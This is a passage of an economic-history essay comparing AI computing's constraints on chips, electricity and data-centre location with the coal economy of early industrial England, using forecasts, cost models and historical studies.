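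The timing suggests that OpenAI's better methods did not come from a shortage of chips, so they don't support the scarcity reading. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that developers had limited compute for training and used it on post-training, which teaches a finished base model to reason and follow instructions, because post-training still took little compute and brought large gains.

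So scarcity probably did steer research away from pretraining, and the acceleration came afterwards. An anonymous LessWrong commenter in *gw's Shortform* (2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research all at once. By then it also had much more compute than its earlier pretraining runs had used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. The commenter treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to know that it is true.

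A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks that gains in compute efficiency, more than extra compute, are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Both explanations could be right, and Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would separate their effects. The curve may also mislead, because OpenAI's test set is small and the company changed how it divides text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend is an artefact of measurement.

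Even if most of the gains came from better methods, OpenAI's researchers developed those methods with far more compute than any Chinese company has. That fits Allen's argument that engineers improved the steam engine where coal was cheap enough to waste. Nothing in the record suggests that OpenAI found these methods because it was running out of chips.

### Jevons and the demand for chips

Better algorithms may not end a chip shortage, even when they let AI do the same work with fewer chips. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, investors decided that AI would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote online that "Jevons paradox strikes again!" because he expected people to use AI more as it became cheaper.

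In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons worried that Britain's coal would become too expensive to mine. Others had told him that more efficient engines and furnaces would save coal. He replied that efficiency made coal more useful and so increased the amount people burned. Between 1830 and 1863, Scottish ironworks cut the coal they needed per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, but their total coal use rose tenfold, so their output must have grown more than thirtyfold.

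Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, which measures how much more AI work people buy when it gets cheaper. Suppose that chips have a constant price and that engineers multiply algorithmic efficiency by $e$. Each unit of work now costs $1/e$ as much, so buyers want $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as much of it, and each unit needs $1/e$ as many chips. The number of chips they want changes by a factor of

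$$e^{\varepsilon-1}$$

If efficiency doubles, chip use rises by about 41% when the elasticity is 1.5, stays the same when it is 1, and falls by about 29% when it is 0.5.

In a shortage, factories can't supply the extra 41%, so the price of chips changes instead. With a fixed number of chips, doubling efficiency doubles the amount of AI work whatever the elasticity. The price of a chip rises by about 26% if the elasticity is 1.5 and halves if it is 0.5. So better algorithms can get more work out of scarce chips while making them more expensive.

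Spending so far looks more consistent with the higher elasticity. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on data centres, equipment and other capital in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, 2026). They plan to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026, about 80% more, according to Fortune's October article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*. Algorithmic efficiency improves roughly threefold a year. If that were the only reason for the extra spending, the formula would give an elasticity of about 1.5.

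Efficiency gains are certainly not the only reason spending has risen. AI models in 2026 can do things that no model could do in 2024, investors are betting on future demand, and some of the money goes to higher memory prices. The true elasticity is probably lower than 1.5, and the spending figures can't show that it is above 1. They do show that three years of rapid efficiency gains have not reduced the demand for chips.

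Moonshot's plans show the same thing on a smaller scale. Its K3 model drew attention because it came close to the best American models with comparatively little compute. Within two weeks of K3's release, the company was reportedly looking for more of Nvidia's advanced chips to train a significantly larger successor (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*).

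## What can stand in for a grid connection

A company that gets its chips still has to power them. In November 2025 Satya Nadella said that Microsoft could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", because it didn't have enough finished buildings with electricity. Michael Thomas, who runs the data firm Cleanview, quotes him in *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 survey of American data centres that plan to generate their own power.

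Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, the agency expects them to use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 if governments keep to their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

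The agency also used satellite images to track 93 very large AI sites. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) puts their projected capacity at around 50 gigawatts. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), compares that with the peak demand of the United Kingdom. At full power all year, the sites would use 438 terawatt-hours, about 85% of the increase the agency expects from all data centres by 2030. Some of the sites are already running and none will run at full power all year, but the forecast evidently depends on fewer than a hundred building projects.

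Developers are short of power for AI at particular sites over the next few years, but the world as a whole is not, because data centres would use only about 3% of its electricity even in 2030.

### Fuel, plant, wires and permission

A grid connection delivers power only if there is fuel (or wind, sunshine or water), enough generating plant to meet peak demand, and transmission lines to carry the electricity. The customer also needs the grid operator's permission. Before the operator grants it, engineers work out how the new load would affect the lines and transformers on the worst day of the year, which equipment would need upgrading, and who should pay.

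Fuel is the smallest of these problems in the United States, where most of the largest sites are planned. Texas has gas from the Permian Basin, and the Marcellus Shale under Pennsylvania and neighbouring states supplies 31% of the country's gas output. Power plants and transmission lines take years to build, and permission has become slow to get because so many people are applying for it.

Tom's Hardware's *Massive AI data center buildouts are squeezing energy supplies* reports that American power supply projects completed in 2022–23 took a median of nearly five years from requesting a connection to switching on, up from less than two in 2008. A new data centre in northern Virginia can wait as long as seven years, Thomas reports, and the utility AEP Ohio signed no new data-centre agreements between March 2023 and July 2025. In Texas, which has never used much more than 85 gigawatts at once,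 large customers were asking for about 226 gigawatts in November 2025, up from 63 at the end of 2024.

Developers will not build everything in the connection queues. A developer can apply in several places and build in one, and the applications it later drops still take up the engineers' time. In 2025 developers withdrew more than 750 gigawatts of proposed power plants from American queues while others added 600, according to S&P Global, a data company. The length of a queue is therefore poor evidence of future demand, although the developers in it still have to wait.

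### Gas turbines and engines

The obvious way to avoid the queue is to build a power plant beside the data centre. Utilities usually buy heavy-duty gas turbines and run them in a combined cycle, which uses the hot exhaust to raise steam and drive a second turbine. GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi control roughly 80% of the market for heavy-duty turbines, and some buyers must wait until the early 2030s for theirs. Only one of the 59 projects in Thomas's survey would use such turbines.

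The others buy what they can get: small turbines derived from aircraft engines, piston engines, generators on trailers, and engines from old Boeing 747s. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI brought mobile gas generators to Memphis and switched on its first chips about four months after starting work on the site. GE says it can install a 35-megawatt trailer unit in 14 days.

Crusoe, which develops data centres for OpenAI, ordered 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator. The turbines total 1.21 gigawatts and cost $1.25 billion, a little over $1 billion per gigawatt for the turbines alone, with first deliveries due in 2027. A site without a grid connection needs spare machines, because some will be under repair and the load changes quickly. The IEA calculates that developers must build 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses. At Boom's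 price, the turbines for a one-gigawatt site would cost about $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion.

Developers have planned far more on-site gas capacity for data centres than they have built. *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) gives a worldwide count by the research firm BloombergNEF. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) gives the IEA's figure for American gas projects, and *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post by a former State Department official, cites a broader one. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026) counts all American gas plants that developers intend to supply data centres directly.

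| Count | What it covers | In development | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | US, all on-site power, mid-2026 | About 90 GW | 1.1 GW | 2 GW |
| Bloomberg Law | World, on-site gas, March 2026 | 114 GW | 7.5 GW | 2 GW |
| *The IEA Weighs in* | Nearly all US, on-site power | 70 GW | 5.6 GW | Not given |
| Kauf | US, on-site gas, June 2026 | 47 GW | About a fifth of projects begun | Not given |
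| Martos | US, gas for data centres, first half of 2026 | 189 GW | Included in the 189 | Not given |

The figures for power capacity under construction differ, probably because they define "under construction" differently. Thomas finds 1.1 gigawatts of power equipment under construction, but 7.8 gigawatts if he counts every project where work has started on the data centre, whether or not it has started on the power plant. The two figures for operating capacity agree, and about three-quarters of Thomas's 2 gigawatts belongs to xAI.

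Thomas expects 2.8 to 3.2 gigawatts to be running by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 by the end of 2027. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas by 2030. According to Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas fired power projects*, about 30% of proposed American gas plants have historically reached operation. Applying that rate to Kauf's 47 gigawatts gives 14, and applying it to Thomas's 90 gives 27. This cruder method nearly matches the IEA's range, but the match may be luck, since the 30% comes from ordinary power plants whose builders were in less of a hurry.

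Orders suggest more on-site capacity. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that SemiAnalysis tracks 75 gigawatts of binding orders for on-site equipment. They have favoured on-site gas since 2025, when others in the industry were calling such projects "science experiments". A binding order is much better evidence than an announcement, but a buyer can still resell a turbine or leave it in a yard for lack of a permit.

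### Fuel cells, batteries, reactors and solar power

Fuel cells make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide than turbines, which helps where neighbours object to a power plant. Bloom Energy, the main supplier, makes about one gigawatt of fuel cells a year and plans to reach two by the end of 2026. A single site in New Mexico, built for Oracle and OpenAI, is due to take 2.45 gigawatts of them.

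In May 2026 the cloud company Nebius agreed to pay Bloom up to $2.6 billion in service fees over ten years, beginning with a phase that guarantees about 250 megawatts. If the fees cover only that phase, the cost is about $119 per megawatt-hour. It would be lower if the fees also cover later phases, and higher if Nebius buys the gas separately.

Batteries only store electricity, so they still need a source of power. Most gas-powered sites need them because the power drawn by AI servers can swing by more than half of its rated level within a second, faster than an engine can follow. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. The batteries planned for Meta's site in Bowling Green, Ohio, can deliver 339 megawatts and hold 678 megawatt-hours, or two hours' supply at full output, which is enough to get a site through an evening peak but not a windless week.

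Restarting a closed nuclear plant is attractive because its grid connection already exists. In September 2024 the power company Constellation agreed to sell Microsoft twenty years of output from an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that had been shut since 2019. Constellation expected the restart to cost about $1.6 billion, or roughly $1.9 billion per gigawatt, and to finish by 2028. That is cheap for nuclear power, but the United States has only a handful of closed reactors in good enough condition to restart. Meta has also contracted for 2.1 gigawatts from plants that already run, which mostly changes who buys the power.

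New small reactors are further off, and Meta's first might supply power around 2030. Conditional deals for small reactors have grown from 25 to 45 gigawatts, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. These deals oblige the buyer to do very little until the reactor works.

Solar panels are quick to install, but even in a sunny place they average only about a quarter of their rated output. To supply one gigawatt around the clock, a developer would need about four gigawatts of panels and 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries, enough to last about 16 hours. That is about 24 times the storage Meta plans at Bowling Green, and cloudy weeks would require more. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, discusses putting AI data centres beside renewable generation, which could reduce the grid reinforcement they need.

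Technology companies buy a great deal of wind and solar power under contracts that may cover more than half of data centres' demand by 2027. These contracts fund generating plant, but the electricity usually goes into the public grid somewhere else, so the buyer still has to wait for a connection. Thomas observes that developers who promise clean energy later almost always build gas first.

### Agreeing to use less at peak hours

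Grid operators plan for the busiest few hours of the year, so wires and power stations have spare capacity for most of it. A data centre that promises to cut its use in those hours can sometimes connect without waiting for new lines. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stuck in connection queues around the world, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency estimates that such flexible connections, together with technology that increases the capacity of existing lines, could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect.

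Agreeing to stop drawing grid power for some hours each year costs a data centre far less than waiting for a full connection. SemiAnalysis estimates that a cloud company renting out AI computing can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. At the middle of that range, shutting down completely for 100 hours a year would lose it about $126 million per gigawatt, or 1.1% of its revenue, while waiting a year for a full connection would lose it $11 billion. A company training a model can stop more easily than one serving customers, because it can save its progress and resume. A company serving customers could run its own generators during those hours, and many data centres already own some for emergencies.

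Agreeing to use less power when the grid is under strain is probably the cheapest substitute for a grid connection, but it has produced the least so far. The estimate that grids could admit 1,600 gigawatts covers power plants and storage as well as data centres. This flexibility is partly compulsory in Texas, where a June 2025 law lets the grid operator disconnect customers above 75 megawatts when the system is under strain. Flexibility does not help a site with no large power line nearby.

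### The queues behind the queue

Developers who generate power on site to avoid the wait for a grid connection have to wait for equipment instead. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and delivery now takes about five years, as long as the median wait for a connection. On-site plants also need transformers, which change the voltage and take two to three years to arrive. The IEA therefore doubts that on-site gas is generally faster for data centres, though it clearly was for xAI.

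Utilities want turbines too, so data centres did not directly cause the surge in orders. But a turbine that goes to a data centre may leave a utility waiting longer for its own, which would prolong the shortage on the grid. Manufacturers have been cautious about expanding, and *The IEA Weighs in* forecasts that they will enlarge existing factories modestly and build few new ones.

The need for skilled labour is harder to measure, but using small machines must increase it. One Texas site will have 620 engines, and Meta's plant in El Paso will have 813 generators. Workers have to pipe gas to each one, wire it and service it, while the data centre next door also needs electricians. A single heavy-duty turbine can produce as much power as two hundred of the engines that Caterpillar sells for these projects.

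Permits cause delays too. New Mexico blocked the pipeline that would have supplied gas to the Oracle and OpenAI site there, and fuel cells need gas just as turbines do. In New Jersey, Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400-megawatt gas plant that most of its $17.4 billion deal with Microsoft depends on.

### What dearer power costs an AI developer

Developers put up with all this because electricity is a small part of what they spend. One gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, or 8.76 million megawatt-hours. Each extra $50 per megawatt-hour therefore costs

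$$8.76 \text{ million} \times \$50 \approx \$440 \text{ million a year}$$

The IEA puts the capital cost of a leading AI data centre, including its computers, at $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. Written off over five years, that is $8 billion to $10 billion a year. At $80 per megawatt-hour, roughly what American industry pays, the electricity costs about $700 million a year. Doubling the price of power would therefore raise the yearly total for capital and electricity by about 7%. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the buildings last longer than five years. At Coalbrookdale in the 1720s and 1730s, doubling the price of coal would have raised the cost of iron by more than half.

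The most that a developer should pay above the normal price to avoid waiting depends on what a year of operation is worth to it. If a gigawatt earns a profit of $\pi$ million dollars a year at normal power prices, the highest premium worth paying, in dollars per megawatt-hour, is

$$\Delta p_{\max} = \frac{\pi}{8.76}$$

With annual revenue of $11 billion, capital costs of $9 billion and electricity costs of $700 million, the developer makes a profit of $1.3 billion and can pay a premium of nearly $150 per megawatt-hour. That premium must cover both the on-site plant and its fuel. If the developer has already bought the chips, it can't recover their cost by leaving them idle. A year of operation then earns $10.3 billion after electricity, so running the chips is better than leaving them idle at any premium below about $1,200 per megawatt-hour.

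Utilities mostly hand out connections in order of application, so developers usually can't pay to move up the queue and spend the money on turbines instead. Ironmasters could not have accepted higher costs in this way, because a difference of a few shillings a ton decided whether a forge would use coke iron. AI developers accept more expensive power within months, and will probably keep doing so while revenue per gigawatt stays near its present level.

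AI developers also have little reason to invent cheaper power. Under the theory of directed technical change, an input that takes 7% of spending attracts far less inventive effort than one that takes half. The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but developers would want most of the changes behind that fall even if electricity were free, because they also get more work out of scarce chips.

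### The argument that the demand will not arrive

Amory Lovins, a physicist who has written on energy efficiency since the 1970s, warned in 2025 that forecasters were overestimating the electricity AI would need. He compared these forecasts to the American coal industry's claim in 1999 that information technology would soon use half of the country's electricity. Companies built hundreds of power stations that proved unnecessary, and their investors lost heavily. American electricity demand hardly grew between about 2007 and 2020.

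Lovins is right about the pipelines. Texas's queue more than tripled in a year, while the IEA's central projection of data centres' electricity use in 2030 rose only from 945 terawatt-hours in the 2025 forecast to 950 in the next and about 1,000 now. But demand is easier to see than it was in 1999. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those built for AI used 50% more. To reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, total use has to grow by about 15.6% a year, slightly slower than in 2025.

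The developer's investment is most vulnerable to a fall in revenue. If the price of AI computing fell by an eighth, the developer would lose the $1.3 billion profit in the example and the reason to buy new chips and turbines. Installed chips would still be worth running, so existing demand would fall more slowly than orders for new equipment.

Lovins wants regulators to make developers guarantee their payments for power, backed by bonds or insurance, so that other customers don't pay for unused plants. AEP Ohio now does something similar by charging data centres for at least 85% of the capacity they request, for twelve years. With on-site generation, the developer or its lenders bear most of the risk from the start. Small turbines on trailers also keep some resale value, unlike a power line to a site where nothing was built.

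### Old machines at a higher price

London builders had to redesign the house before families could burn coal in it, but an AI data centre can run on gas turbines without a comparable redesign because its chips use the same electricity whatever the source. The turbines and engines are existing products, and much of the gas would have gone to power stations anyway. Developers are mostly paying more to get this equipment sooner, which is more like a Tudor Londoner paying to bring firewood from further away than a switch to coal.

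Developers also treat on-site plants as temporary. At El Paso, Meta's generators will run off the grid for the first five years, after which the local utility will probably seek to connect them. At Abilene in Texas, Crusoe is building about a gigawatt of gas generation for OpenAI's training runs, and the plant can become backup once the full grid connection arrives. The IEA reports that most data centre operators prefer the grid. This roughly fits Fressoz's account of energy, in which new sources add to old ones.

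Small reactors, or batteries that can supply power for very long periods, could become a real change of technology, and AI companies are paying some of the early costs. One data-centre operator has signed for the largest battery project ever by energy stored, four times the previous record. Neither technology is likely to supply much of AI's power before 2030, because developers who need electricity sooner are buying gas engines.

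## Where industry and AI computing go when an input is scarce

A developer that can't get power in one place can build in another, and English trades did much the same with coal. The British precedent is best supported on this point, because historians know what coal cost in dozens of towns and roughly how many people lived near the mines.

### Coal, carts and water

To measure what it cost to move coal, Allen (2023), in *The Transportation Revolution and the English Coal Industry, 1695–1842*, collected its price in more than seventy towns around 1695. He traced the route from mine to town in each case, and estimated the transport rates that best accounted for the prices:

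$$p = p_0 + t_s d_s + t_r d_r + t_c d_c$$

Here $p_0$ is the price where the journey began, $d_s$, $d_r$ and $d_c$ are the kilometres travelled by sea, river and cart, and each $t$ is the cost of moving a ton one kilometre by that means. The rates were about 0.03 shillings by sea, 0.04 by river and 0.225 by cart. Coal for shipping cost about 3.8 shillings a ton at Newcastle, so its price doubled after roughly 130 kilometres by sea, 95 by river or 17 by cart.

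Coal prices ranged from 3 shillings a ton at Coalbrookdale to 54 at Hitchin, north of London. Routes and transport rates account for about 95% of the variation between towns.

Trades that burned a lot of fuel gained most from moving close to it, because fuel loses its weight when burned. Horsehay used 5.4 tons of coal to make each ton of iron. At the 1695 rate, carting that coal 20 kilometres would have cost 24 shillings, while carting the finished iron the same distance would have cost 4.5 shillings. Being near coal mattered less as furnaces became more efficient. By about 1890, according to E. A. Wrigley, it was cheaper to carry coke to the iron ore of Lorraine than to carry the ore to the coal of the Ruhr.

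Canals helped most in the Midlands, where hills had limited many mines to customers a cart could reach. By 1842 it cost 0.077 shillings to move a ton one kilometre on a Midlands canal and 0.184 by road. The cheapest mines expanded and the most expensive ones shrank. Staffordshire coal replaced Coalbrookdale's along the lower Severn, and mines in Somerset began selling coal almost as far away as Marlborough. Allen calculates that without canals, moving the coal of 1842 would have cost 29% more.

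Each coalfield supplied much the same part of the country in 1842 as in 1695, even though moving coal had become nearly three times as efficient. Ships, river boats and carts had all improved, so no coalfield gained much advantage over the others.

The other reason was political. Mine owners in the north-east persuaded Parliament to stop coal from the Oxford Canal going down the Thames beyond Oxford. They also persuaded it to cap coal on the Grand Junction Canal, which ran from the Midlands to the edge of London, at 50,000 tons a year. London was then receiving more than two million tons by sea. Allen estimates that without the Thames restriction, Midlands coal might have been cheaper than north-eastern coal as far downriver as Richmond, provided the north-eastern owners had kept their prices up. A writer complained in 1804 that smugglers were openly advertising canal coal in London.

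### Trades and people near the mines

Cheap coal also attracted trades that had no steam engines. In 1700, woollen cloth made up about three-quarters of English exports by value, and people made it in many counties. By the middle of the eighteenth century, about 40% of the men in the trade lived in the West Riding of Yorkshire, and by 1817 75% did, according to counts of occupations in court records, probate records and parish registers (Sugden, Keibek and colleagues, 2023, *Adam Smith revisited*). The first steam-driven woollen mill in Leeds opened only in 1792–93, so much of the trade's move to the West Riding came before steam.

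Yorkshire clothiers needed coal to wash and dye wool, and to heat the houses they worked in. Adam Smith thought the heating mattered most. He wrote in 1776 that winters made fuel a necessity, so its price affected wages, and that "manufactures have confined themselves principally to the coal counties". But the West Riding also had fast streams, cheap food and low wages, and head counts can't separate their effects from coal's.

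Joel Mokyr has doubted that coal mattered so much to where industry located. Coal cost 100% to 150% more in Ireland than in Britain in the early nineteenth century, but outside the metal trades fuel was at most 4% of costs. Mokyr reckoned that expensive coal raised Irish costs by no more than a tenth, and that lower Irish wages should have made up for it. Smith's point about wages partly answers this, because a trade's fuel bill leaves out the coal its workers burned at home.

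Coal's effect on population is hard to measure because people may have opened mines where the population was already growing. *Energy Transitions in the Long Run* (Cherniwchan and Moreno-Cruz, 2026) addresses this problem by using Henry VIII's seizure of the monasteries in the 1530s, which made it easier for landowners to profit from coal in some places than in others. Which places benefited depended largely on what land the monks had held, and that probably had little to do with how fast a county would later grow. Using county populations from 1086 to 1750, the paper estimates that the change from wood to coal raised population density in the affected counties by about 28% by 1750. Spread over the two centuries after the seizure, that is about 0.12% of extra growth a year.

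Warde rejects the seizure as an explanation for the rise of coal because coal use was too widespread and grew too gradually. But the estimate only requires the seizure to have brought the change forward in some counties, not to have caused it nationally. A more practical worry is that England had only about forty counties, so a few unusual ones could affect the result a good deal.

For Europe as a whole, Fernihough and O'Rourke (2021), in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, compared the growth of cities between 1300 and 1900. Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal* gives the number of cities as 2,180. Before 1750, cities near coalfields grew no faster than others, and after 1750 they grew substantially faster. At its simplest, the method is to estimate

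$$\ln N_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\,(\ln C_i \times \text{Post}_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $N_{it}$ is the population of city $i$ in year $t$, $C_i$ measures how close the city is to a coalfield, and $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 once coal-using technology had arrived and 0 before. The term $\alpha_i$ removes anything permanent about a city, such as having a harbour, $\delta_t$ removes growth that all cities shared, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is whatever remains unexplained. That leaves $\beta$ to measure how much more coal mattered after the new technology than before it.

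People may also have searched harder for coal near large cities. Fernihough and O'Rourke therefore predicted closeness to coalfields from closeness to rocks of the Carboniferous period, when much of Europe's coal formed. Cities could not have influenced where those rocks lay.

In the earlier working paper, Fernihough and O'Rourke (2014) subtracted the estimated effect of coal from each city's population in 1900 and concluded that coal-using technology explained at least 60% of the growth in Europe's city populations after 1750. This estimate is less secure than the comparison between cities, because that comparison can't show whether coal added people or only moved them. Suppose two towns of 10,000 people grow to 50,000 and 30,000, and the larger one is on a coalfield. Coal may have added 20,000 people, or it may have drawn 10,000 from the other town and added no one. The difference between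 the towns is 20,000 in both cases.

The two studies seem to disagree about the years before 1750, perhaps partly because cities are a poor guide to where English coal users lived. Daniel Defoe, who toured Yorkshire in the 1720s, found the clothiers of Halifax living in houses scattered over the hillsides, where they had both coal and running water. Cheap fuel could fill a county with villages long before it produced a large city. On the Continent, coal had little effect on city growth until the nineteenth century.

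### Where the AI computers are

Chips are far cheaper to move than coal, relative to their price. Suppose a rack of AI servers weighs a ton and a half and costs $3 million. Flying it across the world at $10 a kilogram would cost $15,000, or 0.5% of its price. By comparison, the sea voyage from Newcastle to London in 1695 raised the price of coal more than fivefold. Once the servers are running, people can use them over a network from almost anywhere.

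Data centres are built near spare power for the same reason that blast furnaces were built near coal. Electricity is a data centre's heavy input, and the centre turns nearly all of it into heat and sends out only data. Data centres also need permission, which only local authorities and grid operators can give.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025 and the European Union had less than 5%. Epoch AI, whose count the study uses, put China second with about 15%. The count covers only clusters that outsiders know about, so it may miss Chinese ones. Europe's publicly reported large AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle,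 Indiana.

To explain where companies build, Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, excluding China. A data centre in the United States would be worth about $10 billion over its life. They then changed one condition at a time.

| Change to the American site | Loss of value over its life |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at double the price | $441 million |
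| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers, with 60% of it passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
| A hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

One study of countries as sites for AI computing concludes that speed matters most. A project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Each figure averages two routes, one with a grid connection and one with temporary gas turbines on site. The Emirates ranked first, with a site worth about 3.5% more than an American one, and Germany ranked last.

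The model probably exaggerates the importance of speed. It assumes that a 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month, or about $24 billion a year per gigawatt, which is roughly twice SemiAnalysis's estimate of what a cloud company can earn. Assuming such high revenue raises the cost of delay and makes electricity look cheap by comparison. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that power costs matter more when data centres are less profitable. Their estimates of the cost of delay are also uneven, at $353 million for the first six months and only $190 million for the next six.

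Companies seem to be building where they can get power quickly. OpenAI switched on the first 147 megawatts at Abilene, Texas, in thirteen months. The American estimate of 24 months assumes a place like Texas, where permission is easier to get than in California or Massachusetts. Developers put off by Germany's congested grid are reportedly looking at Belgium. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its programme for large AI computing sites, and a year later nobody had begun construction.

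Britain, where coal was once easy to get, is now among the slower places to build a data centre. A grid connection takes about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere, so developers have a reason to go north, as the woollen trade once did. Gas turbines on site can shorten the wait, but by the Carnegie figures a typical British project still takes ten months longer than an American one.

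The advantage of a good site is small compared with the eighteenfold range in English coal prices, and small delays can change the ranking of countries. The American site would fall from second to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India, if it opened a year later, and an Indian site would rise from fifth to second if it opened a year sooner. Coalfields kept their advantage for two centuries because coal deposits can't be moved, whereas a government can shorten a queue or let it grow. I therefore expect the location of AI computing to change faster than that of the coal trade did.

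### What pulls against cheap power

China would have a much larger share of AI computing if electricity were the only constraint, but American licensing rules limit the chips its developers can buy and, since November 2026, those they can rent abroad. The Gulf states have energy and capital, but they also need American permission to import chips. Parliament similarly kept Midlands coal out of London, though it did so to protect mine owners' profits, whereas the American government is trying to hold back a rival.

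The recent war between the United States and Iran has made the Gulf riskier. The baseline figures for the Emirates leave out the war, so Phillips-Robins and colleagues also modelled its effects. A short war that delays construction by six months would make a site there worth about 1.7% less than an American one. A long war that delays it by a year would make the site worth 7.8% less and put the Emirates sixth. Iran's military has publicly threatened AI sites, including the one OpenAI's partners are building in Abu Dhabi.

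The long-war figure may be too optimistic. The scenarios assume that insuring against war damage costs 0.5% to 1% of invested capital a year. By one estimate, insurers were charging 5% after the fighting began ($5 million for $100 million of cover) and limiting how much they would cover, so a developer in the Gulf may have to carry much of the risk itself.

The United States also has an advantage in capital, because its largest technology companies account for about two-thirds of the world's spending on AI data centres in 2026, by the Carnegie study's estimate. Their managers know American law and utilities, and their customers are largely there. They can build abroad, but a foreign site has to be clearly faster or cheaper to be worth the trouble.

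Opposition from neighbours can keep data centres out of an area. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in ten states to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

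These votes are good evidence of how strongly people feel where a data centre is in dispute, but weaker evidence of national opinion, because campaigners put measures on the ballot where they expect to win. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so a developer that loses one vote can try elsewhere, and the main harm is the delay. On the Carnegie figures, the American advantage over Canada or Finland would disappear if every rejected project lost a year by starting again in another county.

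Victorian cities had a slower version of the same problem. Economics Observatory describes research by Walker Hanlon, which found that industrial coal smoke held back employment growth in British cities between 1851 and 1911. Few residents could vote against a factory, but they could live elsewhere, and the smoke probably made the cities less pleasant to live in as well as making workers less productive.

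### Laboratories, profits and control

So far, AI companies have moved their computing to places with cheap power, but not the people who design the models. OpenAI and Anthropic have large computing sites in Texas and Indiana, but both still have their headquarters in San Francisco. Google DeepMind runs its research from London, although data centres are slow to build in Britain. Moonshot is based in Beijing but has depended partly on computers overseas.

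The woollen trade moved with its workers because weavers had to sit near the fire. AI researchers can use a computer two thousand kilometres away, and they gain more from being near other researchers and companies that might hire them. In this respect, AI developers are more like London than the West Riding. London had the court, the port and the merchants, and it could buy its fuel. It burned coal from mines 576 kilometres away by sea, paid several times the Newcastle price, and kept growing.

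Part of what Londoners paid for coal went to a cartel and to the government rather than to the people who mined and shipped it. From 1770 the mine owners of the Tyne and Wear together limited sales to the capital, which they could do because nearly all the coal left by two short stretches of river. Allen estimates that in 1842 coal that cost about 5.2 shillings a ton at the pit sold for 11.8 shillings at the quay if it was going to London, a difference of 6.6 shillings. In the 1790s the government also took about 7 shillings a ton in tax.

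In AI, chip sellers, rather than the places that supply electricity, are in the position of those mine owners. Computers and other IT equipment make up about 80% of the cost of building an AI data centre, according to Bank of America research cited in the Carnegie study. Electricity costs only about 6% of a site's revenue, as estimated by SemiAnalysis. A place that supplies the power and waives its taxes to attract a site may therefore receive very little of that revenue.

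Hosting may bring influence even where it brings little money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries that host the computers will shape who controls AI and what values it has. A host government could tax a data centre, inspect it, seize it or cut off its power, as the Royalists cut off London's coal in 1643. But OpenAI's researchers in San Francisco would decide how its models behave whether they ran in Texas or Abu Dhabi. A government that seized the machines would also need new chips within three to six years, from suppliers subject to US rules. Their argument is stronger for countries that also have AI developers and a supply of chips, which at present means the United States and, to a lesser extent, China.

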